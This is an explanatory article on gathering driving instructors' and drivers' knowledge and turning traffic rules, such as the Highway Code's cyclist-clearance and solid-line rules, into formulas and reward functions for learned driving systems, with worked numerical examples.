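Drivers' reports of their general driving style are slightly more accurate. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, sent 62 German drivers a questionnaire that sorts people into styles such as careful, angry or risky. Each driver then took a Porsche Cayenne round the same 71.9-kilometre circuit near Kempten, driving as they usually would while a co-driver gave directions. Sensors recorded acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and the car's distance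 from the centre of its lane. The analysis focused on 49 bends on rural roads.

The questionnaire scores correlated only modestly with the measurements, mainly with acceleration and jerk. Drivers differed greatly in how they placed the car in a bend. The unadjusted answers would have put 87 per cent of the participants in the careful class, which did not match the co-drivers' impressions. Haselberger and colleagues therefore scored each person relative to the group average. This spreads people over the classes, but "careful" then only means more careful than the other participants.

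On average, the drivers kept about 4 centimetres to the right of the lane's centre on straight roads and 15 centimetres in bends. Probably few of them could have said so, but the questionnaire did not cover lane position, so the weak correlations do not show that they would get it wrong. An instructor asked for a rule would more likely say "stay in the middle", and reward terms for lane position usually encode the same rule.

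All of these participants were ordinary drivers. The experiments establish that long practice alone does not prevent drivers from misjudging their own driving, but not that examiners or police drivers misjudge theirs as badly.

### Commentary from the driver's seat

Police driving schools have long had trainees describe the road aloud as they drive, but this kind of commentary has drawbacks as a way to collect expert knowledge. Helman (2008), in *Situational judgement in driver training and assessment*, reviewed the evidence on behalf of the agency that ran the British driving test, which was considering commentary as a way of assessing candidates. He found that giving a commentary makes people drive worse, even highly skilled police drivers. The commentary can suffer too, because a driver who is short of attention will put driving first. Helman adds that people are bad at putting into words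 the knowledge behind complex skills, a problem that commentary does not solve.

He advised collecting the commentary after the situation has passed, or having somebody else drive. In the Dutch study of takeover requests, a professional drove while the assessors commented from the back. The Finnish instructors drove and talked at the same time. Their predictions about other road users may still be good data, since what a rider is about to do does not depend on how smoothly the instructor is steering. But a developer should not use the same drive as a demonstration, because if talking has made the instructor brake late, the policy will learn to brake late. It is safer to record a silent drive and have the instructor comment on the video the same afternoon, although the comments will then include some hindsight.

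Helman could not determine from his review how large the disturbance is, and he called for research to measure it. Meanwhile, developers have used spoken commentary to train models. Wayve, a British company that builds learned driving systems, recorded drivers commenting as they drove and used the material to train LINGO-1, which it presented in 2023. LINGO-1 explains driving scenes and decisions in words. LINGO-2, from 2024, produces both text and driving actions.

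Drivers' commentary is a reasonable source for this purpose because it links what a camera records to what drivers find worth mentioning. It also carries over drivers' mistaken beliefs about their own driving. If they say "I'm leaving two seconds" while leaving one, a model trained on their words will learn to describe a one-second gap as two seconds. A developer can catch this error by comparing the words with the measured gap, but can't check a reason like "I waited because of the bend" this way.

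### Rating clips and choosing between them

Other methods don't require experts to describe what they know. An instructor who can't say what makes a pass too close can still recognise one in a survey clip. If the instructor's scores drop sharply between 1.2 and 1.0 metres of clearance, the working threshold lies in that range, even if the instructor gave a different figure in an interview. For Waymo's 2025 end-to-end driving data set, raters scored several possible trajectories for the same moment in rare and difficult scenes. Developers can then score a new system by how close its plan comes to one that the raters scored highly.

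When raters score trajectories on a numerical scale, one may give a six where another gives an eight, and the same rater may mark more harshly at some times than at others. Raters can avoid the scale by choosing the better of two trajectories, as in the Reasonable Crowd data set of preferences between drives. Each choice carries little information, but many choices can be combined into a score for each trajectory.

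The usual tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every trajectory a score s and assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent.

Take three ways of dealing with a cyclist who is riding at 9 mph on the road with the solid line: wait behind, cross the line and leave 1.5 metres, or squeeze past inside the lane. Twenty instructors compare each pair, with the following (invented) results:

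| Pair | Choices for the first | Choices for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Wait or squeeze | 16 | 4 |
| Cross or wait | 12 | 8 |
| Cross or squeeze | 17 | 3 |

Only differences between scores matter, so squeezing can have a score of 0. Instructors preferred waiting to squeezing by 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 puts waiting at 1.39. They preferred crossing to waiting by 12 to 8, or 1.5 to 1, which adds 0.41 and puts crossing at 1.79. The third pair tests the model, which predicts that crossing beats squeezing by 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or about 17 votes in 20. This matches the 17 votes in the table. Fitting all sixty choices at once by computer gives scores of 0, 1.37 and 1.76.

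If most instructors had preferred squeezing to crossing in the third row, their choices would have run in a circle, and no set of scores could have reproduced them. The model also only ranks trajectories and does not determine whether any of them is acceptable, so if three passes are all dangerous, one will still get the top score. The developer cannot tell from the numbers whether the instructors disliked squeezing because of the clearance or the speed, and has to show them pairs that differ in only one respect to find out.

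In training, a reward model has to evaluate trajectories that nobody has compared. The developer therefore replaces each trajectory's separate score with its return, and adjusts the reward model until the returns predict the experts' choices. A multiplier on the return sets how consistently people are assumed to choose the trajectory with the higher return. When the multiplier is large, even a small difference in return makes the predicted choice nearly certain.

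This assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but their choices may also depend on how capable they believe the agent to be. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general name for training on such judgements.) Participants compared 15 pairs of videos from the CARLA simulator. In each pair, the car drove the same route legally for the same length of time. One drive was brisk and would go wrong if the car made a mistake, and the other was more cautious.

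Before making their choices, one group of participants watched a film of the car overtaking safely and obeying every law, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched no film. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If people from these two groups were paired at random, the one who saw the crash would be the more cautious in some pairs and the less cautious in others, and the first share would be 31 percentage points larger than the second. The control group did not differ significantly from either group.

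The finding is plausible but not yet well established. Of 259 people, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 per group and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The crash film might also have made people warier of fast driving in general. To show that beliefs about the car had changed, Dandekar and colleagues had a language model rate what participants wrote about the skills the car still needed. The ratings were lower after the crash film, as expected, but that does not rule out a general wariness of fast driving.

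If the effect is real, it can lead an agent to attempt manoeuvres that it cannot carry out. An instructor may prefer that the car cross the solid line to pass, because a good driver would do it neatly, even though the car being trained wanders by half a metre and would have done better to wait. Dandekar and colleagues simulated the problem with artificial labellers on a grid with cliffs. When half of the agent's moves could go astray, the average return was −8.45 with labels based on a flawless agent and −7.36 with labels based on the true error rate. When the agent was flawless, labels based on a flawless agent gave 7.92 and labels based on an error-prone one gave 3.47. At an error rate of 0.1, however, labels based on a flawless agent did better than labels based on the true rate.

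Their remedy is to tell labellers about the agent's known limits, or to show them recent drives by the current policy before they choose. Those drives have to be a fair sample, because labellers who see only good ones will prefer bolder driving, and the developer may not realise that the selection caused this.

### Inferring the reward from drives

A demonstration asks even less of the expert, who just drives. Imitation copies the actions. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for the reward function that would make those actions the best choice, in the hope that the reward still applies on roads where the recorded actions do not. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, gives the basic condition, which is that no other policy may earn a higher expected return than the expert's:

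E[G under the expert's policy] ≥ E[G under π], for every policy π

Infinitely many reward functions meet this condition. One of them is zero everywhere, because no policy can then earn more than the expert's. A common way to exclude it is to assume that experts choose each trajectory with a probability proportional to exp(G), so they choose better trajectories more often but not always. When only two trajectories are possible, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the return as the score. If drivers waited behind the cyclist in nine drives out of ten and crossed the line in one, the return for waiting must be higher by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. A reward of zero everywhere is excluded because it would predict an even split.

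Many different rewards still explain the ten drives. The reward could include a penalty of 2.2 for crossing a solid line, a penalty of 2.2 for entering the oncoming lane regardless of the line marking, or a bonus of 2.2 for staying behind cyclists. All three predict that the driver waits nine times in ten, and a thousand more recordings from the same road would not distinguish them. On a road with a broken line, the first reward would not penalize passing, while the other two would still favor waiting. In a lane wide enough to pass the cyclist without leaving it, only the bonus would favor waiting. Recording drives on these other roads, or simply asking the drivers about them, would show which reward fits best.

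A second difficulty arises when the recordings come from different kinds of driver, because standard methods assume that all drivers have the same aims. Koev explains that if half of the drivers are patient and half are pushy, the inferred reward may settle on an arbitrary average or match only one of the groups. If a mostly safe data set includes a few dangerous drivers, the reward reflects some of their aims, and the trained agent crashes more often than one trained on the safe drivers alone. One remedy is to infer several rewards and assign each drive to one of them, but this takes much more computation.

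To remedy this, Koev adds a term that measures how the car's actions affect its neighbours, and lets the designer choose how considerate the car should be. The term moved the learned behaviour in the intended direction in two grid worlds and a simulated intersection, though with artificial experts rather than recorded people. The method was meant to spare the designer from writing down values, but the designer still has to write down this one. Stating it openly seems right, since the drives alone could not determine it.

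Designers can also combine statements with demonstrations. Guo, Hong and Xue (2021), in *Reward Function Design via Human Knowledge Graph and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first set out the characteristics of excellent human driving in a graph, then learned a reward function from expert drives on a highway. They reported that, in a simulator, the resulting policy met human expectations better than one trained with a conventional reward. Using both sources makes sense given the experiments on self-knowledge, because drivers can usually name what matters, such as the gap ahead, but are much less reliable on how large the gap should be.

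### Taking over from the agent

In the last method, the agent drives while the expert supervises, ready to take the controls. A takeover shows when the expert would no longer tolerate the car's behaviour, and the next few seconds show what the expert wanted instead. Like dataset aggregation, this method also yields judgements about the agent's own mistakes. The Dutch assessors who took control because the car had left too large a gap might never have mentioned that in an interview.

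At 30 mph a car covers more than 13 metres in the second it may take a supervisor to notice a problem and act, so the fault usually occurs before the takeover and the developer has to label the preceding seconds as well. It is harder to interpret when a supervisor doesn't intervene, because they may approve of the pass or may have been looking at the oncoming traffic and missed how close the cyclist was. The supervisor's trust in the car probably matters too, as it does with the videos. A supervisor who has watched the car drift twice that morning will take over behind the cyclist sooner than one who has seen it drive well, even if the car does the same thing.

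## Turning a driving rule into a formula

An instructor who says "give the cyclist enough room" usually hasn't specified the details needed to turn that rule into a formula. A simulator can report the positions of the car and the bicycle ten times a second, but those positions alone don't determine whether the car left enough room. To score how the car overtakes, a developer has to decide what "room" means, how to measure it, how much is enough, when exceptions apply, and how much worse one shortfall is than another.

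### From advice to a violation score

"Room" could mean the gap beside the rider, ahead of the rider when the car moves back in, or behind the rider while the car waits. If the instructor means the gap beside the rider, the developer can define d as the distance in metres from the outermost part of the car, usually the mirror, to the outermost part of the bicycle or rider. The car's sensors must be able to measure d. If the perception software draws a box round the bicycle that leaves out 10 centimetres of the rider's elbow, it will measure a 1.4-metre gap as 1.5 metres. The developer also has to define when a pass begins and ends. For example, a pass could last as long as any part of the car is level with any part of the bicycle.

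The Highway Code's old rule was that drivers should give cyclists at least as much room as they would give a car. According to a leaflet from Cycling UK (2019), a cyclists' charity, most police forces took this to mean at least 1.5 metres at up to 30 mph, but the charity still found the wording ambiguous. Its *Why we need minimum safe overtaking distances in the Highway Code* supported a minimum of 1.5 metres below 30 mph and 2 metres above it. Which?'s *New 2022 Highway Code changes* (2022) reports that the revised Code adopted the 1.5-metre figure but specifies only "more space" at higher speeds. A developer can therefore take the passing-distance threshold for 30 mph from the Code but has to choose one for 40 mph.

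The developer should also record how binding the figure is. Cambridgeshire County Council's *Close pass campaign* calls giving enough space "the law" but says that Rule 163 "advises" 1.5 metres. *Highway Code Rule 163* introduces the figure "as a guide", whereas Rule 129 says that drivers "MUST NOT" cross the solid line. A pass at 1.4 metres therefore departs from official guidance but is not necessarily an offence.

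A violation score shows how badly a drive breaks the rule. For clearance, the developer can add up the missing metres over the time for which they are missing:

V = Σ max(0, 1.5 − d) × Δt

The sum runs over the time steps of the pass, and Δt is the length of one step, such as 0.1 seconds. Each step adds zero or more to the total, so extra room at one moment cannot offset too little room at another. The total is measured in metre-seconds.

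If the minimum clearance is 1.5 metres, a car that passes a bicycle with a gap of 0.7 metres is 0.8 metres short. The formula multiplies this shortfall by the time the two are level. If the car is 4.5 metres long and doing 30 mph, and the bicycle is 1.8 metres long and doing 9 mph, they are level for about 0.67 seconds, which gives a score of 0.54 metre-seconds. At 15 mph, the same pass takes 2.3 seconds and scores 1.9. The slower pass therefore scores three and a half times as high, although most riders would probably find the faster one more frightening. An agent trained to minimise this score could reduce its penalty by accelerating. Multiplying each shortfall by the difference in speed as well would give both passes the same score, and increasing the minimum clearance with speed would then give the faster one a higher score.

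The score is also zero for a car that follows a metre behind the rider's back wheel, so the developer needs a separate rule for following distance.

### Rules about time

Many traffic rules concern the order of events, which a single inequality cannot express. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means that something holds at every moment, F that it holds at some moment now or later, and U that one thing holds until another does. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys its use for traffic law. Linear temporal logic deals only with order, while metric temporal logic adds time limits, so a rule can require a car to return to its lane within five seconds.

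Temporal logic operators are stricter than the English words they stand for. A developer might write "Stay behind the cyclist until the road is clear" as "behind U clear", where U means "until". But the standard definition of U requires the road to become clear at some point. If traffic never stops coming and the car waits until the cyclist turns off, it breaks the formula. The developer needs a weaker version of "until" that also allows the car to wait for ever.

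Signal temporal logic applies these operators to measured quantities and can grade the result. The clearance rule becomes:

G (alongside → d ≥ 1.5)

Under the formula, the gap d between the car and the rider must be at least 1.5 metres whenever the car is alongside. The grade, known as robustness, is the smallest value of d − 1.5 during the pass. A pass at 1.7 metres gets +0.2, and a pass at 0.7 metres gets −0.8.

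Unlike the metre-second score, robustness distinguishes a pass that barely keeps the rule from one that keeps it easily, which helps when sensors are inaccurate. But it depends only on the worst moment, so the squeezes at 15 and 30 mph both get −0.8, as would a car that stayed 0.7 metres from the rider for a whole minute. A developer may want robustness for testing and metre-seconds for training, because the agent learns more easily from a penalty at every step.

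### The German overtaking rule

Under German traffic law, a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone following, must return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and must not obstruct the road user they have passed. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) puts these requirements into temporal logic for motorways. The team included computer scientists from Munich and lawyers from Würzburg. They divided the work into codification, which puts a legal sentence into logical form but leaves its difficult words undefined, and concretisation, which defines those words in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations.

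Codification produced three short formulas:

- G (begin-overtaking → safe distance to the rear)
- G (merging ↔ safe to return)
- G (finish-overtaking → safe distance to the rear)

The first formula depends on what "endangered" means in law. The legal commentaries the team consulted allow an overtaking driver to make someone behind slow down, if that person can do so safely. The team therefore took "not endangered" to mean that the car keeps a safe distance. The law sets no fixed distance, but the following vehicle must be able to stop if the one in front brakes hard. The distance this requires depends on the road surface, both speeds and the reaction time.

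Rizaldi and colleagues interpreted "obstructed" the same way, which may have lost some of the law's meaning. In their legal analysis, they add that a returning car must not force others to brake. But a car that pulls in at a safe distance and a lower speed satisfies the third formula, even though the driver behind has to brake.

In the formula, "as soon as possible" means the moment when the gap is large enough for the car to return. The two-way arrow makes this so strict that a driver who waits one time step longer breaks the rule. A police officer would be unlikely to object to a half-second delay. An engineer could allow short delays by adding a time limit, but someone would have to choose that limit.

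To make the rule concrete, the team defined overtaking by lane position. It starts when the car touches the lane divider, continues as the car moves fully into the next lane, and ends when the car is fully back in its original lane. This definition suits motorways but fails when a car passes the cyclist. A car 1.8 metres wide that goes 0.8 metres over the centre line never fully enters the other lane, so the program would not register overtaking and would never check the safe distance. The team used Isabelle, software for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that their code detects lane changes as defined, but such a proof cannot establish that the definition covers everything a court would call overtaking.

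### Prohibitions with exceptions

Prohibitions in traffic law often have exceptions, which are sometimes stated elsewhere. Rule 165 of the Highway Code, in the section *Using the road (159 to 203)*, forbids overtaking across a solid line and adds "but see Rule 129". A programmer who encodes Rule 165 alone will leave out the exceptions in Rule 129.

Defeasible deontic logic deals with this structure. "Deontic" means that it has symbols for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F, from "forbidden", unrelated to the F of temporal logic). "Defeasible" means that a conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. The part of Rule 129 that concerns cyclists could look like this:

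- line: solid line ⇒ F(cross)
- cyclist: solid line, crossing necessary, road clear, rider at 10 mph or less ⇒ P(cross)
- cyclist > line

The last entry gives the exception priority. Behind a rider at 9 mph on a clear road, both rules apply, so the exception prevails and the car may cross. Behind a rider at 12 mph, only the prohibition applies. Without the last entry, the two rules would conflict at 9 mph, and the program would derive neither a prohibition on crossing nor permission to cross.

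The program can apply a rule only if it has established all the conditions. If the sensors cannot show that the road is clear, the exception fails and the car stays behind the rider, which is the safer error. If the camera misses the solid line, the program does not apply the prohibition. The exception permits the car to pass but does not oblige it to, and the car must still leave 1.5 metres. The logic can also express a fallback duty. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) describes chains in which breaking one obligation brings the next into force, such as "leave 1.5 metres; failing that, drop back".

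In *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues applied this logic to overtaking rules in Queensland, Australia. Rule 140 forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. They encoded it as a general prohibition and a permission that overrides it when the driver "has a clear view" and "can safely overtake". The logic handles the "unless" but does not define "safely", so they defined it with thresholds from traffic research, which their program compared with data from a driving simulator.

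A small mistake in an encoding can change what a rule permits. A related paper by the same group, in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022), includes an encoding of Rule 141, which allows a driver to pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe to do so. For this exception, the encoding reuses a condition from another exception, "can be safely overtaken in a marked lane", so a program that followed it would forbid a lawful pass on a road without marked lanes. A lawyer who knows no logic could find the mistake by comparing the English descriptions with the statute.

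Bhuiyan and colleagues tested their system by showing simulated overtaking manoeuvres to 32 drivers, eight of them driver trainers. The drivers agreed with the program about whether a manoeuvre was legal in about 84 per cent of clear cases and 59 per cent of borderline ones, where chance agreement would be 50 per cent. The researchers take the lower figure as a sign that the borderline cases were indeed borderline, but a badly set threshold could produce the same result. They also attribute disagreements to participants' poor knowledge of the law, and some participants, including trainers, did wrongly believe that overtaking on the left was always illegal. But if the participants were unreliable, their agreement in the clear cases is also weaker evidence that the program is right.

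The program checked every 0.05 seconds whether a manoeuvre was legal, and classified the whole manoeuvre as illegal if any check failed. One 11.1-second pass was classified as illegal because of a single failed check. A violation score would have distinguished it from a pass that was illegal throughout.

### Who decides what the words mean

Different people settled the vague words in these examples. Police forces put a number on "as much room as you would a car" before the Highway Code did. Lawyers and computer scientists interpreted "endangered" together, and the Queensland team took its meaning of "safely" from traffic research. No official authority has put a number on "more space" above 30 mph. Recordings could show how much room drivers leave at 40 mph, but the study of following distances found that drivers' usual gaps can be unsafe. In Australia, only the courts can conclusively settle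 what a statute means, and they do not rule on hypothetical cases, so a developer can ask a lawyer for the most likely reading but cannot get a binding one before the car drives.

The largest of these encoding projects tried to reconcile the different readings of the rules. In the same workshop volume, Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe working with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company on the German rules for motorway driving. The lawyers first clarified the terms in each rule. The engineers then broke those terms down into things a car could plausibly observe, and used these to write out the rules.

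Westhofen and colleagues wanted the program and a legal expert to judge the same drives to be lawful, which they call congruence. This can fail even for an ordinary word. An engineer may train a detector for "vehicle" on pictures of cars and lorries, while the lawyer's definition includes rail vehicles. The car may then keep too little distance from a tram even though everyone has approved the rule. The researchers consider perfect congruence unattainable and settle for the more cautious aim that when the program accepts a drive as lawful, the lawyer usually would too.

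One team identified more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them, using over 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of these terms lacked a full definition, about half of them because they were vague legal concepts. Yet only 62 per cent of the formalised rules were complete, because the rest used terms that the team had defined only partly or not at all.

For vague terms, the team often wrote two definitions, one to detect when a driver has certainly kept a rule and one to detect when a driver has certainly broken it. The German rule on following distance, for example, says that the gap must "generally" be large enough to stop. Both definitions exclude vehicles in convoys, but only the one for violations also requires a speed above 10 metres per second, since gaps are often short when a queue starts moving. A car outside a convoy that leaves too short a gap at 5 metres per second therefore meets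 neither definition.

The same approach would suit a cyclist overtaken at 40 mph. The developer could count a gap of 2 metres or more as enough, following the charity's proposal, and a gap of 1.5 metres or less as a violation, since the Code asks for 1.5 metres at 30 mph and more at higher speeds. A person could review the passes in between. A single threshold of 1.75 metres would be easier to program, but it would hide the fact that nobody has settled how much space is enough at 40 mph.

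### When several people encode the same text

People with the same training write different code from the same text. In a two-week experiment in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia encoded parts of the Copyright Act, rather than traffic law, in defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement. In the second, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then worked alone on three other sections. For each pair of coders, the researchers divided the number of terms or rules the two files shared by the average number per file. They repeated the comparison after removing differences in naming, tense and format.

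| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

Much of the disagreement about terms came from spelling differences. The gain in the second week is less impressive because the coders had a shared file of agreed terms. The figures for rules overstate legal disagreement because the program compared text. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, and another may split it into two rules with the same effect. There were only three coders, and the sections differed between weeks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how traffic lawyers would do.

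Some differences did matter. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition, although a court had considered the two separately. Where the text listed things that a decision-maker "shall" consider, one of the three recorded them as plain statements, which removed the obligation. Merging "if necessary" and "provided the road is clear" in Rule 129 into one condition, "safe to cross", would be a similar mistake. The car could then cross the line on an empty road even when it had enough room to pass within its lane.

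Comparing the results the encodings give for the same cases would be a better test than comparing their text. Cristani and colleagues came closer to this in an experiment with seven texts from Italian criminal and private law. They taught the logic to 30 people, selected the 14 who correctly encoded a trial text and scenario, and had them encode all seven texts and scenarios to which the law applied. The error rate averaged 6 per cent. Encoding took about four seconds per character, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters, and people who rated their own expertise higher were only slightly faster. At that speed, encoding Rule 129 would take about 25 minutes, not counting the time needed to decide how to detect a clear road with a sensor.

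Their conclusion that legal coding is reliable seems too strong, because they excluded the people who did badly in the trial and let the others consult one another and correct their work. They acknowledge that this procedure biased the error rate. The coders also reached contradictory conclusions about a man who poisoned his abusive brother, because they had the same statute but disagreed about which facts mattered. One of them thought that years of mistreatment amounted to provocation.

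### Language models as drafters

Encoding a traffic code takes two hours a page, so developers have a reason to let a language model write the first draft. In May 2025, Cristani and colleagues called experiments with automated translation of legal texts "quite disappointing so far". They give no figures, and the remark is too old to show what current models can do.

Manas and colleagues describe a different use of language models, in a system by Cai and colleagues. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, one module retrieves the relevant law, and a language model interprets it and advises the planning software to stop. The system also separates binding laws from guidelines and explains its advice in words. It can adapt to local law without anyone encoding every rule, but Manas and colleagues call it experimental. Because the model interprets the law during the drive, a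 lawyer cannot check each interpretation beforehand. If a model instead drafts a fixed formula in advance, people can inspect and test it before training.

The most dangerous errors in such a draft would probably be plausible ones. A model asked to formalise "more space" above 30 mph might write 2 metres without noting that the Code gives no figure. The developer can require a source for every threshold and run the draft on short cases with known answers. For Rule 129, these would include a rider at 9 mph on a clear road, the same rider with a car coming the other way, a rider at 12 mph, and a lane wide enough to pass without crossing the line. A lawyer should supply the answers, because a model that gets the rule wrong may repeat the mistake in its tests.

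## Combining rules into a reward function

Even when every driving rule has its own violation score, the developer still has to compare drives that break different rules. Suppose the cyclist is riding at 12 mph, too fast for the exception in Rule 129, so crossing the solid line is illegal. If the car passes at about 23 mph without crossing the line, it is 0.8 metres too close to the cyclist for 1.25 seconds and scores 1.0 metre-seconds on the clearance rule. If it crosses the line, the cyclist has enough room, but the car spends 2.25 seconds 0.8 metres over the line and scores 1.8 metre-seconds on a line rule built the same way. If it waits, it breaks neither rule but loses 20 seconds by following the cyclist for about 180 metres instead of driving at 30 mph.

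### Weighted sums

The usual method is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

cost = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

The reward is the negative of that number. In the cyclist example, the developer needs one weight for clearance, one for the line and one for each second of delay.

| Weights (clearance, line, delay) | Squeeze past | Cross the line | Wait | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
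| 10, 2, 0.1 | 10 | 3.6 | 2 | Wait |
| 10, 2, 0.3 | 10 | 3.6 | 6 | Cross |
| 3, 2, 0.3 | 3 | 3.6 | 6 | Squeeze past |

None of these weights looks absurd on paper, but tripling the weight on delay makes the car break the law to save 20 seconds, and then lowering the weight on clearance makes it frighten the cyclist.

Each pair of weights determines how long the car will wait before it crosses the line. With weights of 2 for the line and 0.1 for delay, crossing carries the same penalty as waiting 36 seconds, so the car will break the law whenever it expects to wait longer. If the weight for delay is 0.3, the limit is 12 seconds. If oncoming traffic makes crossing impossible, a car with the weights in the middle row will squeeze past rather than wait more than 33 seconds. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues describes an extreme case in which an obstacle blocks the road for so long that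 crashing into it carries a smaller penalty than continuing to wait.

Raising the weights only postpones the problem. With delay weighted at 0.1, the line's weight must exceed 33 before the car will wait ten minutes, and a long enough wait will still outweigh it. Large penalties also have side effects. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), on a racing-game agent, reports that a fixed penalty for touching the wall either had no effect or made the agent brake fully and stand still, depending on the penalty's size. The researchers replaced it with a penalty that grew with the car's kinetic energy.

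How each score grows with the size of the violation matters as much as its weight. Suppose the car goes 0.4 metres over the line and leaves the cyclist 1.1 metres. With the scores used here, the total penalty for that compromise is exactly halfway between the penalties for squeezing past and crossing fully, so it can never be lower than both. If the developer squares the distances before adding them up, larger violations count disproportionately, and with the weights in the bottom row the compromise has the lowest penalty by far. An examiner might well like it least, since it both breaks the line rule and leaves too little room.

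### Orders of priority

A developer who doesn't want to put a price on safety can rank the rules instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out a way of doing this for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company later absorbed into a joint venture. A rulebook is a set of rules with violation scores and an order of priority, which may leave some rules unranked against each other. It compares two drives x and y as follows:

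x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

x may violate a rule more severely than y does only if y violates a more important rule more severely than x does. If the developer ranks all the rules from most to least important, the comparison works like alphabetical order. The top rule decides, and each lower rule matters only if x and y tie on every rule above it.

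If clearance ranks first, the line second and delay third, squeezing past is ruled out because it is the only option that breaks the clearance rule. Crossing the line is ruled out next, because the line ranks above delay. The car therefore waits, whether that takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. Few instructors would want a learner to hold up traffic for 20 minutes, but under this ranking no delay is long enough to justify crossing the line.

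If the developer ranks clearance above both other rules but doesn't rank the line and delay against each other, squeezing past is still worse than either alternative, but crossing and waiting cannot be compared. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful because they leave choices to whoever builds the car. Their planning software needs a complete order, though, so someone must eventually fill the gaps. One way is to give the line and delay equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum. The weights then again determine how much delay justifies crossing the line. A weight of 2 for the line and 0.3 for delay favours crossing, while 2 and 0.1 favours waiting. No delay can justify squeezing past, because clearance still ranks above both.

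Rulebooks also cover situations in which every option is bad. Censi and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle too late to stop. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying on its side of the double line, the car crosses the line. In a variation, an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane, and the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. They present these as simplified illustrations, but the variation shows how harsh a strict order can be, because a car following it would accept a severe collision that wasn't its fault to avoid a light one that was.

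Strict priority is also sensitive to tiny differences. If a sensor measures a passing distance of 1.49 metres when the rule requires 1.5, avoiding that one-centimetre violation outweighs any delay. And if the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, the best option may be to stay parked, because all driving carries some risk. A tolerance for small violations solves both problems, but someone has to choose how large it should be.

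### Constraints

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer separates what the car should achieve from what it must avoid. The reward covers only aims such as progress and comfort, and each rule has a limit:

maximise E[G] subject to E[Vᵢ] ≤ dᵢ for every rule i

E again means the average over possible drives. If the limits for clearance and the line are both zero, the car waits behind the cyclist. If the limit for the line is 0.18 per encounter, the policy may cross the line in one encounter out of ten, where the wait is longest. The average stays within the limit, although each crossing is illegal.

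During training, the algorithm typically gives each rule a weight λ and adjusts it after every round:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(E[Vᵢ] − dᵢ))

The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent still learns from a weighted sum, but the developer chooses the limits and the algorithm finds the weights. This suits experts, who may not know whether clearance should have a weight of 3 or 10 but can say how many close passes in ten thousand they would tolerate. If no policy can meet all the limits, the formula has no solution, whereas a rulebook can still be used to find the least bad option.

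### Asking experts for weights

If the developer does need weights from experts, the analytic hierarchy process offers an established procedure. Thomas Saaty developed it for decisions with several competing criteria. The expert compares two criteria at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose an instructor calls clearance 5 times as important as the line, the line 3 times as important as delay, and clearance 7 times as important as delay:

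| | Clearance | Line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Line | 1/5 | 1 | 3 |
| Delay | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1 |

The developer calculates the weights by multiplying the three numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and scaling the results so that they add up to 1. Clearance gets 0.73, the line 0.19 and delay 0.08.

The instructor's answers do not quite fit together, since 5 times 3 is 15 and not 7. The consistency check measures how serious this is. It uses λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table, which equals the number of criteria n when the answers fit perfectly and is larger otherwise:

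consistency index = (λ − n) / (n − 1)

Here λ is 3.065, so the index is 0.032. The developer divides it by the average index for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria, and gets a ratio of 0.06. Saaty's usual limit is 0.1, so these answers pass. If the instructor had said that delay was twice as important as clearance, the ratio would have been about 1.2, and the developer would have had to ask again. The check only compares the answers with each other, so an expert can pass it and still be wrong.

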